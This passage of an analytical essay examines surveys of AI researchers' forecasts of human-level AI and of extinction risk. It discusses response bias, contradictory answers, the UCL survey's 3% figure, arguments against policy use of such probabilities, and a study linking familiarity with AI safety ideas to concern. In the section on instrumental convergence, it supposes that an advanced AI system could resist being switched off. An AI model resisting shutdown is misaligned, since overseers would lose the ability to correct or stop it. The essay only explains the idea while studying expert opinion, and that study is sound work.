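| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves and mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, gamma curves and mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves and median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

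(The second row comes from Adamczewski's own calculation with the organisers' method, and differs slightly from their published date of 2116.)

The same people's answers can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. The range between the 20% and 80% dates changes even more. For full automation, it is 55 years in the combined version but 792 years with the mean, because a minority of respondents thought full automation very unlikely even in the distant future. A reader who saw only the combined version might not realize how much experts disagree about when machines will be able to do everything. For 2048, the middle half of the combined curves ranges from 1% to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%.

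One objection to combining the two questions is that it averages contradictory answers. Adamczewski concedes in a footnote to the reanalysis that a purist might call expert opinion undefined, but replies that the organisers already do the same when they merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, and that readers will remember a single date anyway. If there has to be one date, a combined one is fairer than the earlier of two that should have agreed. But anyone with room for two dates should give both, because the gap between them is the best available evidence of how unreliable each is.

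Adamczewski is more confident about another change, showing how widely the respondents disagree. The organisers had drawn a narrow band around their combined curve, which indicates how much the average might have differed with another sample of the same size. The band narrowed in 2023 because more people had responded, even though their forecasts had not converged. Casual readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover nearly the whole chart.

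### The probability of extinction

The surveys' best-known results concern catastrophe. Every respondent in 2023 got a question that assumed HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also got one of three questions about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity:

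| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The organisers emphasise that the medians look consistent, but two of the comparisons make no logical sense. Respondents gave a higher median and a higher mean probability to extinction because people cannot control AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Naming a specific cause probably makes the danger easier to imagine.

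An extremely bad outcome should also be at least as likely as extinction or something similar, since it covers those outcomes and others. The question about extremely bad outcomes even assumed that HLMI would exist, yet its mean was only 9%, compared with about 16% for the general extinction question.

These inconsistencies are much smaller than the one between tasks and occupations. The median is still 5% or 10%, although AI Impacts notes in its 2022 summary that Zhang and colleagues found 2% in a similar survey. The answer format could matter more, since AI Impacts acknowledges that another group gave far lower probabilities when asked for them as "1 in X". It is also unclear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. Some wrote about other disasters in their comments, and Grace has the impression that AI researchers often worry more about those.

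### Did people skip the questions?

The organisers showed the question about extinction within 100 years to only about a quarter of the 2,778 respondents, to keep the survey short and to compare versions of the question. It received 655 answers. Altogether, 2,637 people, or 95% of respondents, answered one of the three extinction questions. Some critics mistakenly concluded from the figure of 655 that most people had skipped the question, and that the results came from the few who took the idea seriously.

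According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. This average excludes questions about the respondent's background, requests for written comments and follow-up questions that only some people got. People most often skipped a question about when AI researchers' own occupation would be automatable, but 90% of those who saw it still answered.

Grace then calculates how much the missing answers could have changed the result in the worst case. About 5% of the people who started the survey did not finish it. If they were the 5% least worried about AI, their answers would have lowered the median. It would have been at about the 47th percentile of the actual answers, based on the lower limit used above for the 2012–2013 poll, (*r* − 0.5) / *r*, with *r* at 95%.

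Suppose that the least worried 5% of those who did reach the end also skipped the extinction question. This leaves 90.25% of the answers, and the true median is at about the 45th percentile of those. The figure there is still 5%, partly because many people choose round numbers, so moving a few percentiles often makes no difference.

A harsher version of the test would include people who looked at some questions but answered none, about 15% of everyone who looked. If all of them were also less worried than the typical respondent, the true median would be at about the 35th percentile, which could well be below 5%. That assumption is extreme, though, because these people could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

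Skipped questions are therefore not a serious problem for this survey, but the 85% of invited researchers who never took part may be. Grace points out that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which makes it unlikely that activists produced the result. Still, those respondents agreed to take the survey, and we can't infer from their answers what the researchers who declined would have said.

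### The 2024 survey and a forecast that missed

AI Impacts published the results of the fourth survey in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The outcome of one of the respondents' forecasts is already known.

The surveys ask about dozens of specific tasks as well as human-level AI. One task is to choose a problem from a list of mathematical problems that have gone unsolved for many years and solve it without further human help. The examples include the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a prize of $1 million. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible by 2050. That is three years later than the forecast for HLMI, which is odd because HLMI is supposed to include every task that people can do.

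In the next survey, in December 2024, the median date for the mathematics task was still decades away, at about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, so the forecast would look far too late even without the Navier–Stokes result.

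A median of 2054 does not mean that the researchers had ruled out 2026. Half of the probability lay before 2054, and some of that belonged to the next two years. As a rough illustration, suppose that a forecaster expected the same chance of success in every year and an even chance within 30 years. The probability of success within the first 21 months would be

1 − 0.5^(1.75/30)

or about 4%. If a calibrated forecaster gives 25 separate events a 4% chance each, one of them should happen on average. A survey with dozens of questions will produce some surprises, and people will remember those better than the forecasts that turned out well.

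This single miss therefore cannot show that the respondents were badly calibrated. It does count against their forecast for this task, because someone who had given success by September 2026 a 40% chance would have assigned ten times the probability to what happened as someone who gave it 4%. Publishing in the field also did not lead the typical respondent to expect a breakthrough less than two years away. Many respondents may have worked on other parts of AI and known little about mathematical reasoning, and the survey had no way to give more weight to those who knew more.

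Todd found that many other forecasts from the same period were also too slow, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. But these errors are not independent, because a general speed-up in AI would make forecasts about many tasks look late at once. They also don't show that the researchers' dates for HLMI are 28 years too late. A computer can check a mathematical proof, which makes it easier to train AI systems to find one, whereas HLMI would also require machines to do surgery, repair buildings and manage people. Errors in one decade also may not continue in the next. In the 1972 poll of computer scientists, the median date for a machine with adult human intelligence was about 2022, which was, if anything, too early.

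The task forecasts offer a better test than any single miss. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave 35 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so most of the 50% dates will have passed by 2033. Someone could then count how many tasks AI could do by their 50% dates. They could also compare the two versions of the question, since half the respondents gave dates for fixed probabilities and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates. The mathematics result slightly favours the version with fixed probabilities, because that version produces earlier forecasts. To settle the matter, the organisers would need to publish in advance how they will decide whether AI can do each task.

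## A survey that asked researchers for views instead of probabilities

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes and worries without asking for probabilities. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), objects that forecasting surveys such as AI Impacts' treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain and divided they are. Only 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk, roughly the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, as their main worry. Someone can easily worry most about something else and still give extinction or something similar a 5% chance, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, though some readers took the two results to be contradictory.

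### Who took part

The UCL team collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related sections of an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and sent two reminders but offered no payment.

| | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
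| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Named a main worry | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started their survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gave that survey's rate as 4% and compared it with 15% for her own. The comparison is unfair because the 15% includes people who answered only some of the questions. Among people who reached the end, AI Impacts still had a much higher rate, 14% compared with 5.3% for O'Donovan and colleagues.

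Grace also criticises the UCL team for leaving out 20% of the completed surveys and for not reporting any attempt to measure non-response bias. The team kept only completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on a consent form, which presumably explains the exclusions. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. The share of all invitees whose main worry is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%, by the worst-case reasoning used for the 2012–2013 poll.

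The two surveys also define AI researchers differently. UCL's list includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, while AI Impacts invites authors from six leading conferences and journals. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Some of the difference in their results could therefore come from who was invited.

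### How 3% and 5% can both be right

Respondents to the UCL survey answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. One member of the research team sorted a tenth of the answers into categories. The team refined the categories and then sorted the remaining answers by hand, giving each answer up to three categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked 16th, at 3.4%.

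The boundary between existential risk and neighbouring categories is partly a matter of judgement. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control", which is about whether AI systems act as people intend (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of the answers, and perhaps fewer because some answers were in more than one category. If the team had used one broad category for losing control of advanced AI, it might have been among the leading worries. But a broad category for all kinds of harmful or careless use would have been larger, at nearly 25%.

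More importantly, respondents could name only one main worry, so a small share for one harm does not mean that few people are concerned about it. Only 8.8% named misinformation as their main worry, but when another question in the same survey let respondents tick as many harms as they liked on a list, 77% ticked misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025). The two questions also differ in other ways, since ticking a harm only means that AI could cause it.

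We can infer almost nothing about researchers' median probability of extinction from the UCL result. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI is 95% likely to make misinformation worse and 5% likely to cause extinction. She might well name misinformation as her main worry, because she sees it every day and expects it to affect people she knows. If every researcher thought as she does, the median probability of extinction would be 5% and nobody would name extinction. If instead 3% of researchers thought extinction almost certain and the rest thought it impossible, 3% would name it and the median would be zero.

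Answers to open questions also tend to reflect whatever comes to mind first. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has run polls on AI risk, sees open questions as a way to learn about people's spontaneous perceptions of risk, which differ from the ratings they give to risks on a list. AI Impacts' questions mention extinction, so they can't show whether researchers would have thought of it without a prompt.

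The results are still in some tension. A 5% chance of extinction would be an enormous risk, and we might expect someone who had thought carefully about it to mention it first. That answer was rare, which suggests that many researchers who say 5% in a survey don't give the possibility much weight in their everyday thinking. They may consider it too distant to worry about, or they may have produced the number only because somebody asked.

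Headlines lost these distinctions. Karanam, a member of the UCL team, titled an article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered "Our survey suggests not", although the survey had asked only about the greatest worry. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), on the website Intelligibberish, has the same mistake in its title, but its first lines correctly describe the 3% as a figure about top concerns. The same reading would imply that only 7% of AI researchers worry about jobs. The 5% median is also easy to misread, because "researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" sounds like a shared estimate. TIME more accurately reported that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

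O'Donovan and colleagues also go too far when they infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. These answers are hard to interpret because the survey didn't define the term, but they don't suggest that most researchers have ruled out very powerful AI.

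Asking the same people for both priorities and probabilities would avoid much of the confusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, did this. The experts put weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, concentration of power and false information among the most important risks. They also gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so these figures are not comparable with probabilities of extinction.

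One clear advantage of asking researchers for their views is that they know the answers. An AI researcher may have no idea how likely extinction is but can report what worries them, or whether they want AI development to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Policymakers can use that result without deciding whether anyone can forecast a catastrophe, although they still have to judge whether the researchers' preferences are well founded.

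### The argument for refusing to give a number

Some people skip forecasting surveys because they are busy. Mitchell ignored the AI Impacts invitation and told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. But the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and then declined to answer them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that such numbers should not guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they object to governments relying on these probabilities, because they think governments should be able to justify restrictions to the people they affect. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, or to researchers and companies using them. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability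 to a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither comparison is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

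Forecasters can also use a tested theory. No asteroid has caused a catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much less frequent impacts become as asteroid size increases. They can extrapolate to the frequency of large impacts and use physics to estimate the damage. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.

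That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which might deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions can hide a habit of greatly exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score.

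Organisers can make the problem easier by asking both forecasters the same questions, because luck then affects both scores in much the same way. By a rough calculation, about 80,000 forecasts are then enough, or about 800 if the questions cover only events with a true probability below 1%. Across those 800 forecasts, the cautious forecaster's answers would imply eight events, when only about four should happen. Organisers could therefore use questions about floods or bank failures to test whether someone exaggerates small risks. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about similar events would still apply, as it does to seed questions.

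Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how policymakers interpret unsupported numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine many researchers' figures.

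A reader of their essay raised the further difficulty that a forecast may already allow for people's response to the risk. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, governments would probably try to divert it. A forecast that allowed for this might put the risk close to zero, even though governments would still need to act. Similarly, an expert might put the risk from AI at 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they regulate strictly. To give a single probability, this expert also has to forecast what governments will do, and readers can't tell how much the answer depends on that.

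### Decisions made without numbers

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that governments cannot avoid guessing, because choosing whether to hurry a technology along or regulate it carefully already involves a guess about its benefits and harms. Grace thinks the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Her more modest reason for asking is that the survey disproved the common claim that nobody working in AI worried about existential risk, whether or not the researchers' numbers were accurate.

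The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety partly because he did not know how worried to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, this would save over eight million lives on average, since the world has more than eight billion people. His calculation relies on an unstated guess that the probability is at least 0.1% to begin with, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million would have to reject it.

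Narayanan and Kapoor make guesses too, such as that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. When another reader asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable, they answered that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. They recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible where such policies exist, but a government still has to decide how wide a range to consider, and some measures are justified only if the risk is high.

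A number doesn't have to be precise to be useful for such a decision. In a comment that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed in his newsletter, a PhD student working on AI risk models suggested starting with the decision and finding the probability at which it would change. In the simplest case, a precaution that costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L* is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than

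*C* / *L*

If a loss would be 100 times the cost of the precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1%. Experts who put the risk at 3% and 40% should then both favor the precaution, while one who puts it at 0.1% should not. An expert who refuses to give a figure may still be willing to say whether the risk is above 1%.

Grace's reply shows that people still have to guess when they do without numbers, but it doesn't show that AI researchers guess well. It is still in doubt whether they are "relatively well-informed" about extinction. Her practical advice is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the argument suggests, since she thinks people should usually respond to the forecasts with more careful analysis and should not act on the exact figures.

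### What people mean by "likely"

Experts who don't want to give a probability often describe the risk in words. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the near future. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI leading to extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". Readers can't tell from Christiano's wording whether his estimate is higher or lower than Nanda's.

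American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when they wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a later exercise, 23 NATO officers read sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability, and gave each one a percentage. They largely agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the other expressions.

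Publishing definitions of probability words doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probabilities sentences from the panel's reports expressed. Their answers were typically closer to 50% than the definitions allowed, even when they could look the definitions up. The answers matched the definitions better when the sentences included the numerical range beside the word.

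People can therefore seem to agree when they answer in words, even if their probabilities differ widely. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of an AI society, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. That majority could include both someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 40%, though the two would probably support very different policies.

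### When 50% means "I don't know"

Numbers can be vague too. In surveys that ask people to write in a probability, 50% is often suspiciously common. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, argue that many people who write 50% are using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to say that they have no idea. People gave this answer less often when they chose from a printed scale of probabilities.

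The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, followed up with people who had put their chance of living to 75 at 50%. It asked whether they thought living and dying were equally likely or were just unsure. Most said they were unsure.

When an event is unlikely, answers of 50% that mean "no idea" can distort the mean considerably. The mean answer to AI Impacts' general question about extinction was 16.2%. If, hypothetically, one respondent in ten had written 50% to mean "no idea", the mean without those answers would have been about 12.4%. Removing them would probably have changed the median much less.

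People also round their answers. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Manski and Molinari, 2010) found that most answers in the Health and Retirement Study were multiples of five or ten. Manski and Molinari used each person's answers to other questions to judge how much that person rounds. If someone uses only 0%, 50% and 100%, an answer of 50% could mean anything from 25% to 75%. If the person also gives answers such as 30% and 80%, an answer of 50% more plausibly means 45% to 55%.

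Rounding matters most for small probabilities, because someone who rounds 0.1% up to 1% multiplies the stated risk by ten. Critics of the AI Impacts survey have suggested that "5%" might mean some tiny probability. Grace replies that a person who meant one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. This is convincing about rounding, but a person who had never thought about the question might still choose 5% as a conventional way to say "small". Rounding also makes the gap between medians of 5% and 10% look more important than it is, since few people choose a number between them.

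### Offering "don't know" as an answer

The obvious remedy for a meaningless 50% is to let people tick "don't know". Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, asked Americans about an agricultural trade bill that almost nobody could have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion when the question did not mention the option of having no opinion, and about 10% when it did. Mentioning the option evidently removes many answers from people who have no real opinion.

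A "no opinion" option can also remove real opinions. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose "no opinion" more often late in the survey and when they were making little effort, which suggests that some used it to avoid thinking. The remaining answers were no more consistent over time, as they should have been if the option mainly removed empty ones. These experiments concerned the public's attitudes, so they are only a rough guide to how experts would behave when asked for probabilities.

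In the UCL survey, 5% of the researchers answered "don't know" when asked whether companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available text and images, compared with 25% of the British public in a separate poll. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their survey that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain, but this one small comparison suggests the opposite. However, it concerns a policy opinion, and researchers might be much more willing to answer "don't know" about the probability of extinction.

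### Thirty experts who don't know

Suppose that organisers ask 100 experts how likely AI is to cause a certain kind of catastrophe by 2100. Fifteen say 1%, 25 say 5%, 20 say 10% and 10 say 50%. The other 30 tick "don't know". The organisers could leave these 30 out, count each of them as 50%, or allow each of them to be anywhere from 0% to 100%:

| Treatment of "don't know" | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
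|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 12.0% | 5% | 43% |
| Counted as 50% | 23.4% | 10% | 60% |
| Anywhere from 0% to 100% | 8.4% to 38.4% | 5% to 10% | 30% to 60% |

Leaving out the 30 experts who ticked "don't know" gives a correct summary of the 70 who gave an estimate. That summary describes all 100 only if the 30 would have given similar numbers, but they may have ticked "don't know" because they see the question differently.

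Counting them as 50% skews the results upward, because most of the experts who gave a number think the catastrophe unlikely. Adding 30 answers of 50% nearly doubles the mean and doubles the median. It raises the median and the share of answers that are at least 10% as much as adding 30 answers of 100% would.

The full range assumes nothing about the 30, so the mean is very uncertain, because each of them could move the mean by up to one percentage point. The median is much less uncertain, because adding 30 answers at either end could move it no further than 5% or 10%. If the answers were more varied, the range for the median would be wider.

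This range shows what the results could have been if all 100 experts had given a number. But some of the 30 who gave none may not have a number in mind, in which case nothing is missing from the data. The organisers should then publish, beside the median, the finding that nearly a third of the experts could not give an estimate.

How much the 30 matter also depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth taking when the mean probability is above 1%, their answers make no difference, because the mean is at least 8.4% whatever they think. If the threshold is 20%, they could change the decision. The organisers could then ask them only whether the probability is above or below 20%, which is easier than giving an exact figure. If all 30 said "below", the mean could be no higher than 14.4%, so the organisers would know that the precaution wasn't worth taking without needing exact figures from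 them.

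## Do AI researchers know the subject they are asked about?

Surveys rarely check how much the experts who give a probability know about the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, the field that studies how to stop AI systems from causing harm. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Most knew little or nothing about one of the field's central ideas, and those who were least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about the risk. Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The survey can't establish that, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the research.

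### How many had heard of instrumental convergence

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the conferences AI Impacts uses. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some of Field's professional contacts, and participants in the Cambridge AI safety fellowship where Field carried out the project.

Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms from 0 to 4: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, know it well. Four of the terms came from AI safety:

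| Term | Meaning | At most heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same subgoals | 63% | 21% |
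| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence matters most for estimates of risk. A machine built to prove theorems and a machine built to make money have different goals, but both will achieve more if they stay switched on and acquire resources. If the idea is right, an advanced AI system could resist being switched off even though nobody designed it to.

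According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the detailed results at least 37% had. The 21% are those who knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it, and another 16% knew a little. The real figure is probably higher than 37%, because the other 63% include people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. The other four terms came from ordinary machine learning. One was empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Many of the respondents probably do this routinely, but 43% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Similarly, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

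The ratings also depend on people's honesty and memory. Field did not test whether respondents could explain the terms, or include an invented term to catch those who claim to know terms they don't.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5. The more familiar they were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are generally overstated (a correlation of −0.23). In the conclusion, Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. If all 111 people answered both questions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05.

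Another comparison shows a clearer gap. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or a fair amount, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

A few safety researchers may be responsible for much of the correlation. They made up 9% of respondents, or about ten people if that percentage covers all 111, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship. The average opinions that Field reports for them are all whole numbers of sevenths, such as 1.57 and 4.71, so these averages probably come from only seven people. Suppose that familiarity and opinion are unrelated among the safety researchers and also unrelated among everyone else. The correlation across the whole sample is then

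*s*(1 − *s*) × (gap in familiarity) × (gap in opinion) / (*a* × *b*)

where *s* is the safety researchers' share of the sample, the gaps are between their averages and everyone else's, and *a* and *b* are the standard deviations of familiarity and opinion. Their share was about 7%. They rated the statement that risks are overstated about 1.7 points lower than the others did, and the standard deviation of opinion was 1.2. Field does not give the other two figures as numbers, but reasonable guesses are a familiarity gap of 2.3 points and a standard deviation of 1.3. The result is

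0.07 × 0.93 × 2.3 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.16

Seven people could therefore account for most of the −0.23 correlation, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether they do.

Even if the link remained after that check, it could have several causes. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry. People who already worry may read more and come across the term. Or a third factor may lead to both, such as having colleagues who often discuss AI risk. Selection could matter too, and Field accepts that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

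Even proof that knowledge causes concern would not show that the concern is justified. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it, because believers have more reason to learn the words. The arguments for AI risk are much better than those for astrology, but a correlation between vocabulary and belief can't show that they are better. Field did not measure whether anyone's judgements were accurate. A fairer test of knowledge would also cover the best arguments against AI risk, which some safety researchers may know poorly.

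The less concerned respondents were not simply indifferent either. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These people may have understood the arguments and taken them seriously, but still thought that others exaggerate.

### The reading experiment

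Field ran a small experiment, which can separate the effect of knowledge from the habits of people who seek it out. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings: an explanation of alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of several technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control text, a magazine article about a technical way to prevent misuse of AI, did not mention existential risk.

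Readers became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Field plots the changes in a chart but does not give figures. The strongly worded scenario and the magazine article had similar effects.

This result is weak evidence in either direction. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing one warning with the control would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, conventionally a large effect. Reading a short passage is also a poor substitute for knowing a field.

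Still, the result counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics mainly lack information. Field explains this by saying that the experts hold stable worldviews, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent, and that they may become defensive when challenged. Some of the written comments suggest a simpler reason, which is that some respondents understood the arguments and rejected them. One respondent, for example, complained that a text extended a trend without any reason to think it would continue.

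A better experiment would randomly assign some researchers to a several-week course on AI safety and others to a course on something else, then compare their estimates months later. It would also need to keep unconvinced researchers from dropping out, because their departure would make the course look more persuasive than it was.

### People who had hardly thought about it

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI authors how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five possible answers included "very little" (for example, the person could not remember thinking about it) and "a little" (for example, it had come up in conversation a few times). People who chose either of these gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, the same as the whole group.

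This counts against a simple version of Field's inference, in which people dismiss the risk because they have not encountered the arguments. Those who had thought more gave similar or somewhat higher figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says only that they "seem to give higher numbers". The medians can be equal despite such a difference, because so many people answer exactly 5%. If 30% of one group and 45% of another give more than 5%, the median can still be 5% in both.

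The organisers also use this pattern to argue that adding example odds for rare events to the question would probably not lower their respondents' figures drastically, though it did for college graduates in another study. But differences between respondents don't show how any one respondent's answer would change. People who chose to think about AI risk may have been more worried from the start, which is also a problem in Field's survey.

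Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, which supports Grace's view that activists did not produce the 5% figure. The equal medians also support that view, but they make the figure weaker evidence of expert knowledge. If researchers who can't remember thinking about a question give the same typical answer as everyone else, studying the question may have had little effect on that answer.

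### An evening at Harvard

A poll at a public event shows how easily people can change such numbers. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's views before and after the event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

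The poll used AI Impacts' general question about extinction, with the added assumption that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. The median overstates the change, since the mean rose by only 6 percentage points and 61% of people did not change their answer.

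The less people had known about the subject, the more they tended to move:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject. The experts' decline comes from two people, so it could easily be chance, and the experts were self-described.

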